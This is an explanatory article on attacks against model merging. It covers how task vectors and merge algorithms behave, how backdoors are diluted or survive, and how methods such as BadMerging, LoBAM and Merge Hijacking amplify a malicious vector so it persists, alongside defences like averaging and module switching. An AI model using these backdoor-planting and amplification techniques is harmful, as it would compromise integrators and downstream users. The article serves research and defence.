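# Attacks on model merging: how a malicious task vector can survive being merged

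## How models are merged and where a malicious supplier comes in

Model merging combines several neural networks into one by doing arithmetic on their weights, the numbers that determine how a network turns an input into an output. A developer who wants one language model to handle mathematics, medical questions and detailed instructions can download three models, each trained by someone else for one of those jobs, and add together the changes that training made to their weights. Merging needs neither further training nor the original training data, and it runs on ordinary processors.

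Merging is open to attack because the integrator, the person or organisation that chooses and merges the models, often takes them from public platforms, where their origin is largely unverified (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026, *RogueMerge*). A supplier, who provides one of these models, can train a harmful behaviour into it and publish it as a useful specialist. The integrator, not the supplier, then decides which models to combine and how much of each to use. Researchers disagree about whether the behaviour survives, and much of the disagreement depends on the arithmetic of merging. Some have found that merging removes planted behaviour, and others that the merged model inherits it. Zhang's group argues that it survives reliably only if the attacker has trained it against simulated merges.

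### Task vectors and the merge formula

Every merge starts from a base model, the shared pretrained model from which developers fine-tuned all the models to be merged. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specialised dataset, and it shifts the weights slightly. Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights, one by one, leaves a list of changes as long as the model itself: about eight billion numbers for Llama-3-8B, an open language model from Meta that recurs in the experiments on merging attacks. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, named this list a task vector. The standard merge adds up task vectors:

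merged weights = base weights + c₁τ₁ + c₂τ₂ + … + cₙτₙ

Each τ is a task vector and each c is a merging coefficient, the number by which the integrator multiplies that vector before adding it to the base model. With one vector and a coefficient of 1, the formula returns the fine-tuned model. In a real merge the coefficients are usually much smaller. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.3 as the usual value for every vector, however many there are. That paper is an earlier study of attacks on merged image classifiers and has the same lead author as *RogueMerge*. A plain average of n models uses a coefficient of 1/n for every vector.

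Adding task vectors works as well as it does because they mostly don't interfere with each other. Ilharco and colleagues compared vectors for different image-recognition tasks and found them close to orthogonal, meaning that they point in nearly unrelated directions. The main exceptions were vectors for similar tasks, such as two datasets of digits. When they added the vectors in pairs, the merged model kept on average 98.9% of the separate specialist models' accuracy. With all eight vectors, it kept 91.2%.

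The arithmetic is the same for skills and harmful behaviour. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a small early language model, on toxic internet comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the task vector from the base model lowered the share to 0.8%. They intended this as a way to remove bad behaviour, but it also shows that a task vector can contain bad behaviour and that anyone who adds the vector at full strength gets that behaviour.

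The models must share an architecture because the formula combines them weight by weight. Each entry in one task vector has to correspond to the same entry in every other, which is impossible if the networks' layers differ in number or shape. A shared architecture is not enough, however. Two networks that started training from different random weights can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, so averaging them position by position mixes unrelated quantities. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) explain in *TIES-Merging* that models fine-tuned from one base share the early part of their training path, which is why an integrator can usually merge them without first working out which units match. A few methods can merge different architectures, but research on attacks concentrates on models that share one.

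### How six algorithms change the sum

Task arithmetic applies the formula unchanged, usually with one coefficient for all vectors. Integrators with spare test data usually search for the coefficient that scores best. The other five algorithms in the attack experiments also add combined task vectors to a base model, but they alter the vectors before or during the addition. Their designers made these changes to reduce interference between honest models, not to improve security.

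TIES (Trim, Elect Sign and Merge) addresses two sources of interference that Yadav and colleagues identified: many small changes that contribute nothing, and models that push the same weight in opposite directions. It first keeps only the largest entries of each task vector and sets the rest to zero. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining entries and takes the sign of the total, so a few large entries can outweigh a greater number of small ones. It averages only the nonzero entries with that sign and multiplies the result by a scaling coefficient. Yadav and colleagues found that keeping the top 20% of entries performed about as well as keeping all of them. They recommended keeping 20% and using a scaling coefficient of 1 when the integrator has no data for tuning. *BadMerging* uses a coefficient of 0.3 for TIES as well.

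DARE, short for Drop And REscale, randomly thins each task vector before the integrator merges them by task arithmetic, TIES or some other rule. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, set a randomly chosen share p of the entries to zero and divide the rest by 1 − p. At p = 0.9, about nine in ten entries become zero and the rest become ten times as large. Rescaling limits the damage because it preserves the vector's expected effect. If the vector adds Δh to a unit's output, dropping entries and multiplying the rest by γ gives an expected addition of (1 − p) × γ × Δh, which equals Δh when γ = 1/(1 − p). In their tests, DARE removed 90% and sometimes 99% of the entries with little loss of performance, whereas dropping 30% or 40% without rescaling made the results noticeably worse. The calculation applies to malicious and benign vectors alike, but it describes only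 the average, and a particular random draw could remove the few entries that a behaviour depends on.

DARE gives every entry the same probability of removal, while DELLA makes that probability depend on size. According to the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), DELLA ranks the entries of each layer by absolute size and is less likely to remove the larger ones. The developers of the LFM2 language models followed this step with the sign election and averaging from TIES, and they also tried DARE in the same combination. An attacker who correctly guesses the algorithm may therefore still not anticipate the steps it is combined with.

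Model Breadcrumbs removes both the smallest and the largest entries in each layer, according to *MergePrint* (2024), a paper on ownership marks that persist through merging. The survey *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (2024) explains that the largest entries are outliers that add noise, and that removing them makes the merge depend less on the exact settings. Unlike the other five methods, AIM (Activation-Informed Merging) uses activations, the signals that pass through a network while it processes text. According to Zhang, He and colleagues, it scales each weight separately based on these signals, so a task vector no longer has a single coefficient.

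### A merge of three weights

The example below uses invented numbers and a model with only three weights to show what two of these algorithms do to a supplied vector. Two benign suppliers contribute vectors A and B, a third supplier contributes the last vector, and the integrator uses a coefficient of 0.3.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign vector A | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
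| Benign vector B | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| Supplied vector | −0.2 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Change under task arithmetic | 0.48 | −0.09 | 0.51 |
| Change under TIES | 0.27 | −0.18 | 0.60 |
| Task arithmetic, without the supplied vector | 0.54 | −0.12 | −0.09 |
| TIES, without the supplied vector | 0.27 | −0.18 | −0.12 |

Task arithmetic adds the entries in each column and multiplies the sum by 0.3. The third column sums to 1.7, so its merged value is 0.51. The supplier's entry of 2.0 shrinks to 0.60, and the benign models reduce that by only 0.09.

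In this TIES example, the integrator keeps the two largest entries of each vector by magnitude, which leaves (1.0, 0, −0.4), (0.8, −0.6, 0) and (−0.2, 0, 2.0). The column totals are 1.6, −0.6 and 1.6, so the prevailing signs are plus, minus and plus. In the first column, the supplied −0.2 has the wrong sign and is dropped, and the mean of 1.0 and 0.8 is 0.9. In the third column, vector A's −0.4 is dropped, which leaves only 2.0. The merged vector is therefore (0.9, −0.6, 2.0), and multiplying it by 0.3 gives (0.27, −0.18, 0.60).

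The last two rows of the table show the clean merge, which is the same merge without the malicious model. The literature on these attacks uses it as the standard of comparison. Under TIES, the first two weights are the same with and without the supplied vector, but the third changes from −0.12 to 0.60. The designers of TIES added a step to protect influential entries from interference, and here it also protected the supplied entry, because it discarded the one benign value that opposed it and did not divide by the number of models. At the default scale of 1 that Yadav and colleagues recommend, the whole 2.0 would go into the merged model.

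The other algorithms would treat the same entry differently. At a drop rate of one half, DARE either removes the 2.0 or doubles it to 4.0. DELLA is more likely to keep it than to keep its smaller neighbours. Model Breadcrumbs could well remove it, because the upper cut is meant to remove entries much larger than the rest.

The example also makes the attack look easier than it is. Yu and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning changes most weights by less than 0.002, so a single change as large as 2.0 would not normally occur. A behaviour in a language model also depends on a great many weights, some of which may survive a merge while others do not. Experiments are needed to show whether the behaviour survives too.

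### What the attacker controls and what the attacker knows

The studies of merging attacks share one basic threat model, a statement of what the attacker can do and know. The attacker is a malicious supplier who contributes exactly one model; all the others come from honest suppliers. Separating that one contribution from the rest turns the merge formula into this:

merged weights = base weights + (attacker's coefficient × attacker's task vector) + benign update

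The benign update is the combined weight change from all the non-malicious models. The attacker has full control over the malicious task vector because nobody supervises its training. The integrator chooses the coefficient and determines the benign update by selecting the other models.

The attacker knows the base model. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) explicitly assume this in *Merge Hijacking*, a backdoor attack on merged language models, because the base models people merge are usually open. Their attacker has the architecture and all the pretrained weights, but does not know which merging algorithm or settings the integrator will use, how many other models will be merged, or what tasks those models perform. Zhang, He and colleagues assume much the same. Their attacker has training data for the advertised task and a small set of publicly available attack examples, but no access to the other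 suppliers' data or task vectors.

A malicious supplier can get a model into a merge in two ways. In the first, which is the setting for most of the later work, the attacker publishes a model on an open platform and shows that it performs well, hoping that integrators who select by performance will pick it. In the second, Zhang, Chi and colleagues imagine several companies that each train a model on private data and agree to merge the results, and one of the companies cheats. The cheating company does not depend on being picked, because its partners have already agreed to include its model.

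Besides carrying a harmful behaviour that survives merging, the supplied model has to perform its advertised task about as well as a benign one, or an integrator who tests it beforehand will leave it out. The merged model also has to perform well, or the integrator will try another combination. Both models have to pass any inspection the integrator carries out, and *RogueMerge* assumes the integrator has full access to every weight of every submitted model and of the merged model.

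The experiments measure only what happens after an integrator has merged the malicious model. Their success rates therefore do not include the probability that an integrator picks that model from the many on offer, which may be small on an open platform.

### The four threats

Most of the earlier attacks on merging use backdoors. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a particular word in a text or a small pattern in an image. For example, a model that otherwise reads traffic signs correctly could mistake a speed-limit sign for a stop sign whenever the trigger pattern is present. Merging can extend such an attack to tasks that other suppliers contributed. Zhang, Chi and colleagues distinguish these attacks from attacks on the task that the malicious model was supposed to perform. The traffic-sign error can come from a malicious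 model that was supplied for a different task.

Zhang, He and colleagues study three further threats alongside backdoors:

- Prompt injection makes a model follow an instruction that someone has slipped into its input in place of the instruction from the user or the operator. A typical case is a document that a user asks the model to summarise and that contains a command of its own.
- Jailbreaking gets a model to produce harmful content that its safety training taught it to refuse.
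- System prompt extraction makes a model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that an operator writes to configure it, word for word.

These three attacks exploit weaknesses that models already have, so their results should be read differently from those for backdoors. An unmodified model has no reason to produce the attacker's chosen output when given a backdoor trigger, and the success rate in a clean merge is zero. But people have been injecting instructions, jailbreaking models and extracting system prompts since chatbots first came on the market, without any merging. In *RogueMerge*, the malicious supplier's weights make the merged model give way more often to familiar kinds of attack prompt.

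### Measuring success and usefulness

The attack success rate is the share of attack prompts on which the model does what the attacker wants. The table gives the success criterion that Zhang, He and colleagues use for each threat and the rates they measured in clean merges of Llama-3-8B models, averaged over task arithmetic, TIES, DELLA and AIM. In-domain prompts are unseen prompts from the same source as the attacker's training prompts, and out-of-domain prompts are unseen prompts from other sources.

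| Threat | What counts as success | Clean merge, in-domain | Clean merge, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | The output contains the attacker's chosen text exactly | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt injection | The model carries out the injected task, scored by that task's own metric | 29.5% | 34.6% |
| Jailbreaking | WildGuard, an automatic safety classifier, judges that the output breaks the safety rules | 2% | 27% |
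| System prompt extraction | The output reproduces the system prompt exactly | 7.8% | 8% |

Zhang, He and colleagues use the final success rate as a direct measure of their attack's effect because, they argue, clean merges strongly resist these threats. Their results support this for backdoors and nearly support it for system prompt extraction. Clean merges are less resistant to prompt injection and to jailbreaking with out-of-domain prompts, where more than a quarter of attempts succeed with no malicious supplier involved, even though the jailbreaking merges include an additional model trained for safety. A jailbreaking rate of 40% on those prompts would therefore be a rise of 13 percentage points over the clean merge. For every threat except the backdoor, the difference from the clean merge is the better measure of the attack's effect.

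The prompt-injection score depends on how well the model answers the injected instructions, which are themselves test questions, some of them in mathematics. If the model abandons the user's request and answers the injected question wrongly, that adds nothing to the score. The score is therefore limited by the model's ability and understates how often the model was diverted.

The researchers drew 100 attack prompts from each test dataset, and each in-domain figure comes from a single dataset. With a sample that small, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Gaps of 60 or 80 points between attacks are far outside that range, but gaps of three or four points could easily be due to chance.

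The second measure, the utility ratio, covers usefulness. It is a model's score on ordinary tasks divided by the base model's score, averaged over the tasks. The published scores for the clean merge under task arithmetic are as follows.

| Task | Base model | Clean merge | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 20.3 | 29.7 | 146% |
| Mathematics | 53.6 | 60.5 | 113% |
| Multilingual questions | 43.4 | 46.0 | 106% |
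| Medical questions | 15.2 | 19.1 | 126% |
| Average | | | 123% |

A merged model normally has a ratio above 100%, because the base model never had the specialised training. A malicious merge should therefore be compared with the clean merge, which scored 123% here. A malicious merge that scored 105% would beat the base model but lose most of the improvement the integrator wanted from merging. The average also gives great weight to tasks on which the base model did poorly. Instruction following alone accounts for half of the 23-point gain.

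Zhang, He and colleagues calculate the same ratio for the supplied model before merging, on its advertised task, because an integrator sees that score when deciding whether to include the model. An honest instruction-following model scores 226%, which a malicious one has to match. Yuan and colleagues instead compare the raw task scores of the malicious and clean merges, so their utility figures are on a different scale from those in *RogueMerge*. Both papers define the backdoor success rate as the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the attacker's chosen output.

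## The view that merging dilutes planted behaviour

The argument for dilution is based on the merge formula. At the usual coefficient of 0.3, the merged model contains only three tenths of the attacker's weight change, but the attacker trained the behaviour to work with the full change applied. If the behaviour needs most of that change, merging removes it, even if the integrator doesn't know it was there.

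### Backdoors in merged image classifiers

Zhang, Chi and colleagues tested this in 2024 with four existing backdoor attacks on image classifiers. They planted each backdoor in one model and merged that model with five benign ones, trained on other tasks such as recognising cars, pets and traffic signs. All six were built from CLIP, a base model that matches images to text. The trigger was a patch covering 1% of the image. The table gives the attack success rates when the malicious model's task was CIFAR-100, a standard collection of images in 100 classes.

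| Attack | Before merging | Task arithmetic | TIES | Highest of five merging algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| LabelConsistent | 89.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| TrojanNN | 100% | 8.4% | 2.4% | 8.4% |
| Dynamic Backdoor | 100% | 20.9% | 12.9% | 28.3% |

The researchers repeated the test with a second malicious task. Across both tasks, 35 of the 40 merged results are below 10%. Three results, all from Dynamic Backdoor, are slightly above 20%, although the paper's introduction says every rate after merging is below that. Dynamic Backdoor adjusts the trigger pattern during fine-tuning, and Zhang, Chi and colleagues suggest that the resulting pattern may have some effect even on a model without the backdoor.

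### Why a smaller coefficient switches the backdoor off

A CLIP classifier converts an image into features, a list of numbers that describes its content. It compares these features with those of each class name and picks the closest match. The suppliers leave the text half of the model unchanged, so a backdoor works only if the triggered image's features are closest to those of the target class name.

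Zhang, Chi and colleagues plotted these features while varying the attacker's coefficient. At a coefficient of 1, the triggered images formed a compact cluster inside the target region. The benign update barely disturbed them because it had not been trained to connect the trigger with any class. As the coefficient fell towards 0, the features gradually left the cluster and scattered. At 0, the merged model contains only the clean base model and the benign update, so each image's real content determines where its features fall.

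A backdoor can disappear abruptly even when the features move gradually. Suppose that on a triggered photo of a dog, the class "dog" beats the target class by 6 points at a merging coefficient c of 0, and the target beats "dog" by 4 points at c = 1. If the gap changes linearly, the target's lead is −6 + 10c. At c = 0.3, the merged model includes 30% of the attacker's weight change, but "dog" still leads by 3 points and the photo is not misclassified. The target wins only when c is above 0.6.

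The same scaling harms ordinary skills much less. The unmodified CLIP model already averaged 59.1% accuracy on the six tasks, and the clean merge under task arithmetic raised that to 76.5%. A benign task vector improves answers that are often already right or nearly right, while a backdoor has to overturn a correct answer. This difference probably explains why a coefficient of 0.3 can keep much of the benefit of fine-tuning but lose the backdoor.

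### Language models have to get every token right

Merging weakened the backdoor even more in the language-model experiments of Zhang, He and colleagues. As a baseline for their own attack, they fine-tuned a Llama-3-8B model on instruction following and a backdoor together, without designing the backdoor to survive merging. The backdoor worked 100% of the time before merging and 0% of the time after they merged the model with specialists in mathematics, medicine and multilingual questions. The 0% result held for all four algorithms in the main comparison and for both in-domain and out-of-domain prompts.

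They attribute the result to how language models generate text. A model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Merging slightly shifts the probabilities at every step. Once the model picks a wrong token, the rest of the output builds on it and is likely to drift further. Because only an exact match counts as success, one wrong token makes the backdoor fail.

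The probability of producing a 20-token target is the product of 20 probabilities, one for each token given that the earlier ones were correct. If each token survives merging with probability 0.95, the whole string survives with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 0.80 per token, the figure is about 1%. A classifier makes a single decision, so a survival probability of 0.80 would leave its backdoor working 80% of the time.

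But compounding errors are probably not the whole explanation. The target text in these experiments was a short web address. If it were five tokens long, a survival probability of 0.80 per token would still leave a success rate of 33%. The measured rate was 0%, so at least one token, perhaps the first, must have become very unlikely. The trigger had probably lost most of its influence before errors could accumulate, much as it did in the image classifiers.

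Merging weakened attacks less when they didn't depend on one exact string. With the same plain fine-tuning, jailbreaking on out-of-domain prompts succeeded 39.9% of the time after merging, averaged over the four algorithms, compared with 27% in the clean merge. In-domain prompt injection succeeded 42.8% of the time, compared with 29.5%. These increases of about 13 points are modest for samples of this size, but they suggest that merging can erase a backdoor and still leave a general weakness partly in place.

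### Merging as a defence

If merging removes backdoors, an integrator could use it as a defence. In *Here's a Free Lunch*, Arora, He and colleagues (2024) proposed averaging a suspect model with other models trained for the same task. The integrator needs no training data or knowledge of the trigger, and the other models may contain backdoors too, as long as the backdoors differ.

The main experiments used BERT, a small language model from 2018, fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews are positive or negative. Five malicious versions, each with a different kind of trigger, were made by corrupting 20% of the training examples. Averaging any one of these with a single benign model left attack success rates between 34.7% and 66.1%. Averaging all five with the benign model cut the mean rate from 95.0% to 23.1% without reducing accuracy on ordinary reviews. Even a benign model scored 18.4%, because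 any triggered review it misjudges in the attacker's favour counts as a success, so the backdoors added less than five percentage points after the five were merged.

The number of models merged mattered a great deal. In another test, Arora and colleagues combined a malicious film-review model with benign models trained on other reviews, from IMDB, Yelp and Amazon. Where several combinations were possible, the table gives the range.

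| Benign models added | Attacker's coefficient | Success rate, rare-word trigger | Success rate, inserted-sentence trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1/2 | 78.0–99.5% | 23.9–99.4% |
| Two | 1/3 | 22.3–53.8% | 6.2–30.5% |
| Three | 1/4 | 13.1% | 5.1% |

Merging in one other model reduced the backdoor's success rate by a lot or hardly at all, depending on the model. Training length also mattered. When the malicious model was trained for nine passes over its data and the one benign model it was merged with for three, the backdoor still worked 67.3% of the time. An integrator who downloads models usually can't check how long they were trained.

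The table also shows why dilution depends on the averaging rule. Under this rule, the coefficients must add up to 1, so each extra model lowers the attacker's share. Task arithmetic usually uses a fixed coefficient, so adding models does not cause this reduction.

Arora and colleagues found the same effect in generated text. They averaged a benign model with language models that the organisers of a 2023 backdoor-detection contest had trained to produce harmful target strings. The attack's success rate fell from 98.5% to 2.0%, even though the attacker's coefficient was as high as one half. This agrees with the collapse in *RogueMerge*.

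In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the defence to language models that grade other models' answers. Their malicious judge, based on the open model Mistral-7B, gave the top mark to 93.8% of answers that contained the trigger. Averaging it with a second poisoned judge reduced this to 0%. The merged judge agreed with GPT-4o-mini, the reference grader, on 53.8% of ordinary answers, up from 45.0%. The test had only 80 questions, so chance could explain the gain in agreement, but not the drop from 93.8% to 0%.

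### Replacing averages with whole modules

Some of the same researchers were later less confident about averaging. In *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, Li, Arora and colleagues (2025) point out that it typically needs three to six related models to work well. Averaging is also less effective when several models share a backdoor, because adding more copies of the shared part doesn't shrink it.

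They analyse the problem in a network with two layers and no nonlinear steps. Let W₁ and W₂ be the base model's weights in the two layers, and ΔW₁ and ΔW₂ the changes that a backdoor makes. Multiplying out (W₂ + ΔW₂)(W₁ + ΔW₁) gives the original function W₂W₁ plus a backdoor part:

backdoor part ≈ W₂ΔW₁ + ΔW₂W₁

The approximation drops the product ΔW₂ΔW₁, which Li and colleagues found to be much smaller. Averaging two models halves both terms of each model's backdoor, so the whole pattern remains at half strength. Module switching takes the first layer from one model and the second from the other, so each backdoor keeps one term at full strength and loses the other. They prove that, in this simple network, the two possible switched models differ from their source models, on average, at least as much as the averaged model does.

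In a real language model, the method swaps blocks of weights between models within each layer. A search program looks for arrangements in which neighbouring blocks come from different models, so that no backdoor keeps an unbroken path through the network. The integrator then uses 20 to 50 clean examples per class to choose among the resulting models. The search took 2.6 hours for two models, but the integrator can reuse its result for any models with the same architecture.

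One experiment used a benign model and a model containing a rare-word backdoor, both based on RoBERTa-large. The benign model alone had an attack success rate of 4.1%.

| Method | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No merging | 100% |
| TIES | 69.2% |
| DARE | 43.2% |
| Plain average | 39.3% |
| Module switching | 12.2% |

TIES preserved far more of the backdoor than averaging did. This fits the earlier three-weight example, in which TIES protected a large malicious entry. Switching had a smaller advantage when both models contained backdoors. For a pair with rare-word and synonym triggers, switching left an average success rate of 40.4%, compared with 62.2% for averaging.

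*From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) proposes a remedy for merged models in which a backdoor has survived. The integrator trains an additional task vector to counteract backdoors and merges it into the affected model. This remedy still uses merging, but it no longer relies on ordinary models to dilute the backdoor.

### Attackers who did not expect a merge

The defence experiments mostly combined models trained for the same task, which Arora and colleagues list as a requirement. A benign film-review model has learned the correct answers for the reviews that the attacker wants misjudged, so its task vector may counteract the backdoor. A mathematics model's task vector lacks this correction. When an integrator combines different specialists, protection has to come mainly from the small coefficient, and the strong results for same-task averaging may not carry over.

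A more serious limit is that the attackers in nearly all these experiments were not trying to make their backdoors survive a merge. They trained a backdoor to work in a finished model and stopped once it did. Li and colleagues did test an attacker who knew which blocks the integrator would take from the malicious model, and a different arrangement of blocks still defeated the attack. But the experiments with plain averaging covered only attackers who had not planned for it.

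*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) is a harder test of dilution, because its backdoor is designed to become active when an integrator merges the model. Under plain averaging, the backdoor succeeded 91.7% of the time with two models and 87.5% with three, but only 16.7% with four, 4.2% with five and zero with six or seven. These percentages are all multiples of 1/24, which suggests a small set of test prompts, but the fall is too steep to be chance. Dilution therefore defeated an attack built for merging, though only at coefficients of a quarter or less, and the attack's designers had not optimised it to resist dilution. The image-classifier results changed more sharply when the attacker planned for an unknown coefficient. Zhang, Chi and colleagues' own attack, which did this, succeeded more than 96% of the time on the malicious model's task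 in the same six-model merges that had defeated the older backdoors.

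## The view that merged models inherit what a supplied model carries

The merge formula is another reason to expect inheritance. A coefficient of 0.3 reduces the attacker's weight change to three tenths of its size, and the other suppliers' changes cancel little of what remains. A planted behaviour should therefore survive if the reduced change is still enough to produce it, and an attacker who expects a merge can try to make it large enough.

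### How much the benign models cancel

The argument depends on the angles between task vectors, which cosine similarity measures. It is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Zhang, Chi and colleagues found an average cosine of only 0.042 between task vectors for different image tasks. Zhang, He and colleagues made a more relevant comparison, between attack vectors and benign task vectors, and found averages of −0.01 for backdoors and 0.006 for jailbreaking.

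Suppose that the attacker's vector has length 1 and that the integrator merges it with three benign vectors of the same length. Each benign vector has a cosine of 0.042 with the attacker's, and all four coefficients are 0.3. Along the direction of the attack, the contributions are:

attacker's model: 0.3 × 1 = 0.3

benign models: 3 × 0.3 × 0.042 ≈ 0.038

The total is 0.338 if all three benign vectors point partly towards the attack, and 0.262 if they all point partly away from it. The coefficient therefore causes nearly all the weakening, since it removes 0.7 of the original change and the benign models remove at most another 0.038. With the cosine of −0.01 for backdoors, they would remove 0.009.

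This near-orthogonality holds only for unrelated tasks. *Backdoor Vectors* (Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) reports cosines of 0.54 to 0.56 between image models fine-tuned for the same task. Most of that overlap presumably comes from the skill the models share, so it doesn't show whether the benign models strengthen or weaken a backdoor. For same-task merges, the useful comparison is between the benign vectors and the part of the malicious vector that encodes the attack.

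The example also assumes vectors of equal length. A benign vector twice as long as the attacker's would have twice the effect, and a few pairs can overlap much more than the average cosine indicates.

### Vectors at right angles can still interact

Orthogonal updates can still change each other's effects, because a neural network's output is not a simple sum of its weights. For example, a small network might multiply its input by two weights in turn, both equal to 1 in the base model. For an input of 1, an attack that raises the first weight to 3 increases the output by 2. If a benign update lowers the second weight to 0.5, the attack increases the output by only 1. The benign update halves the attack's effect, even though the two updates change different weights and their cosine is exactly 0.

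Conversely, a benign update can amplify an attack orthogonal to it. Pawlak's group acknowledges assuming, like much of the merging literature, that the effects of task vectors add up. The group expects this to hold for large models with extensive pretraining, but tested it only on image classifiers.

Zhang, Chi and colleagues tested how much these interactions matter by repeating their attack with the benign task vectors, which a real attacker would not have. Success rose from 98.1% to 100% on the malicious model's own task and from 96.3% to 97.9% on another supplier's task, so not knowing the benign update had lowered success by less than two percentage points. But the effects build up as more models are merged. When the researchers went from two merged models to eight and kept the attacker's coefficient unchanged, success on the malicious model's task fell from 100% to 92.5%.

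### A trigger that works at every coefficient

BadMerging, the attack in these experiments, makes the backdoor work at every merging coefficient from 0 to 1 inclusive, because the attacker doesn't know which one will be used.

At a coefficient of 0, the trigger has to work on a clean model. This is possible because someone with access to a clean image classifier's weights can search for a small pattern that makes it assign almost any image to the target class. The attacker searches on the base model, and a pattern that works there usually works on the clean merge too. For the malicious model's own task, such a pattern succeeded 95.9% to 98.3% of the time on models that contained only the base weights and the benign update.

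At a coefficient of 1, the attacker's fine-tuning makes the trigger work. The values in between are harder. Zhang, Chi and colleagues found images that the model misclassified as intended at 0 and at 1 but not at 0.3. They therefore added a term to the training loss, the number that training tries to reduce. This feature-interpolation loss uses a blend of the features that the two models extract from a triggered image:

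blended features = p × malicious model's features + (1 − p) × base model's features

The fraction p stands in for the unknown coefficient and varies at random during training. The loss is high when the classifier does not assign the blend to the target class.

The researchers attribute the failures at 0.3 to the curved boundary of the target class. That explanation is doubtful. A CLIP classifier's scores are linear in the features, so a blend of two points inside the target region is always inside it. The features of a real merged model probably do not lie on the straight line between the two endpoints. The loss may help mainly because it forces a wide margin. In the earlier example, the target class trailed "dog" by 6 points in the base model and led by 4 in the malicious one. For a blend with p = 0.3 to be classified as the target, the malicious model's lead would have to exceed 14 points.

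The next table shows what each part of the attack contributes when the malicious model's task is CIFAR-100. The first column shows results for a merge without the attacker's model, and the last shows results for the attacker's model alone.

| Version of the attack | Coefficient 0 | Task arithmetic, 0.3 | Unmerged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised trigger, honest fine-tuning | 96.4% | 18.2% | 0.45% |
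| Feature-interpolation loss, no optimised trigger | not reported | 21.8% | 100% |
| Both | 96.4% | 98.1% | 100% |

The first row suggests honest fine-tuning repairs the weakness the trigger exploits, since the trigger works less often when the merge contains more of the honest specialist. Malicious fine-tuning prevents that repair and adds a backdoor. The two parts are far more effective together than alone.

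The first row is also the fairest baseline, because it uses the same trigger with no malicious model in the merge. Compared with that baseline, including the malicious model raised the success rate by 80 percentage points under task arithmetic, but by only 47 points under TIES, from 52.3% to 99.3%. Zhang, Chi and colleagues explain that TIES produces a merged model closer to the base model, on which the trigger already works.

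Pawlak and colleagues call such patterns inherent triggers and consider them the main source of the danger. In their tests, these triggers worked on the base model before any malicious training and still worked after several clean models had been merged, whereas an ordinary fixed patch had no effect unless a malicious model was present. This difference arises because the merge formula applies no coefficient to the base weights, so any weakness in them enters the merged model at full strength.

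BadMerging can also attack tasks that other suppliers contributed. The attacker needs the name of the target class and a few pictures of it, but not the rest of the other supplier's data. Because the suppliers share CLIP's text encoder, a class name has the same features in every model. When the malicious contribution was a CIFAR-100 model, the attack's success rate ranged from 89.2% to almost 100% across five merging algorithms and target classes from five other tasks.

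Here the benign models interfered more. On the clean merge, the trigger alone succeeded only 48.8% to 64.1% of the time. Zhang, Chi and colleagues attribute this to the benign vector trained for the task under attack. The attacker also knew less about that task, which probably explains part of the gap. Adding the malicious vector brought the success rate back above 90% in most settings.

The merged model's accuracy would give an integrator little reason for suspicion. Under task arithmetic, it averaged 76.4% with the malicious model included and 76.5% without it.

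### Amplifying the part that carries the attack

BadMerging depends on full fine-tuning, which updates every weight and takes a lot of compute for large models. Many developers instead use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added weights. In *LoBAM*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that using LoRA reduced BadMerging's success rate from 98.6% to 57.3% on the malicious model's task and from 98.3% to 35.3% on another supplier's task.

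They suspect that LoRA changes the weights too little. Full fine-tuning moved the malicious model 129.4 from the base model, and LoRA moved it 5.3. The honest models in their tests, which were also fully fine-tuned, were 61.8 away.

These distances change the earlier example considerably. At a coefficient of 0.3, a vector of length 5.3 contributes 1.6 along its own direction. Three benign vectors of length 61.8, each with a cosine of 0.042, could together add or subtract up to 2.3 along that direction. If the cosine from *BadMerging* applies here too, benign vectors could outweigh a short attack vector even though they are nearly orthogonal to it.

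LoBAM compensates by enlarging the attack. The attacker trains an honest and a malicious model for the same task, then subtracts the honest model from the malicious one. This removes most of the skill that both models learned, so the difference mostly represents the attack. The attacker multiplies this difference by a factor and adds it to the honest model. Merging then scales the advertised skill by the merging coefficient alone, while the attack is scaled by the coefficient times the factor.

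A factor of about 3.3 would offset a coefficient of 0.3. Yin and colleagues found that success levelled off at a factor of about 3.5 on the malicious model's task and 4.5 on another supplier's task. The first figure is close to 3.3, which supports the basic arithmetic of dilution and shows how easily an attacker can reverse the dilution. The factor has an upper limit, because a supplied model unusually far from the base model would attract attention.

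The LoBAM attack succeeded in 95% to 100% of cases on the largest image model under simple averaging, task arithmetic and TIES. AdaMerging, which learns a separate coefficient for each model from unlabelled data, reduced this to between 71% and 90%. On the smaller image models, the attack succeeded at least 97% of the time even with AdaMerging.

Yin and colleagues argue that amplification works because it selects the right part of the model. They report that multiplying all the malicious model's weights by more than 2 reduced the attack's success rate to below 1%. But this also multiplied the base weights, which would damage almost any network. A fairer test would have multiplied only the malicious task vector. They also cite an earlier finding that attacks and ordinary skills occupy mostly separate layers, but they did not measure this in their own models.

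*Merge Hijacking* applies the idea to language models. Yuan and colleagues compute the difference between a backdoored and a clean model, both trained on a mixture of text tasks so that the backdoor does not depend on any one of them. They make this vector sparse by keeping mainly its larger entries, and enlarge those that remain, much as DELLA does when merging models. Finally, they amplify the result, add it to the base model and train the resulting model for its advertised task.

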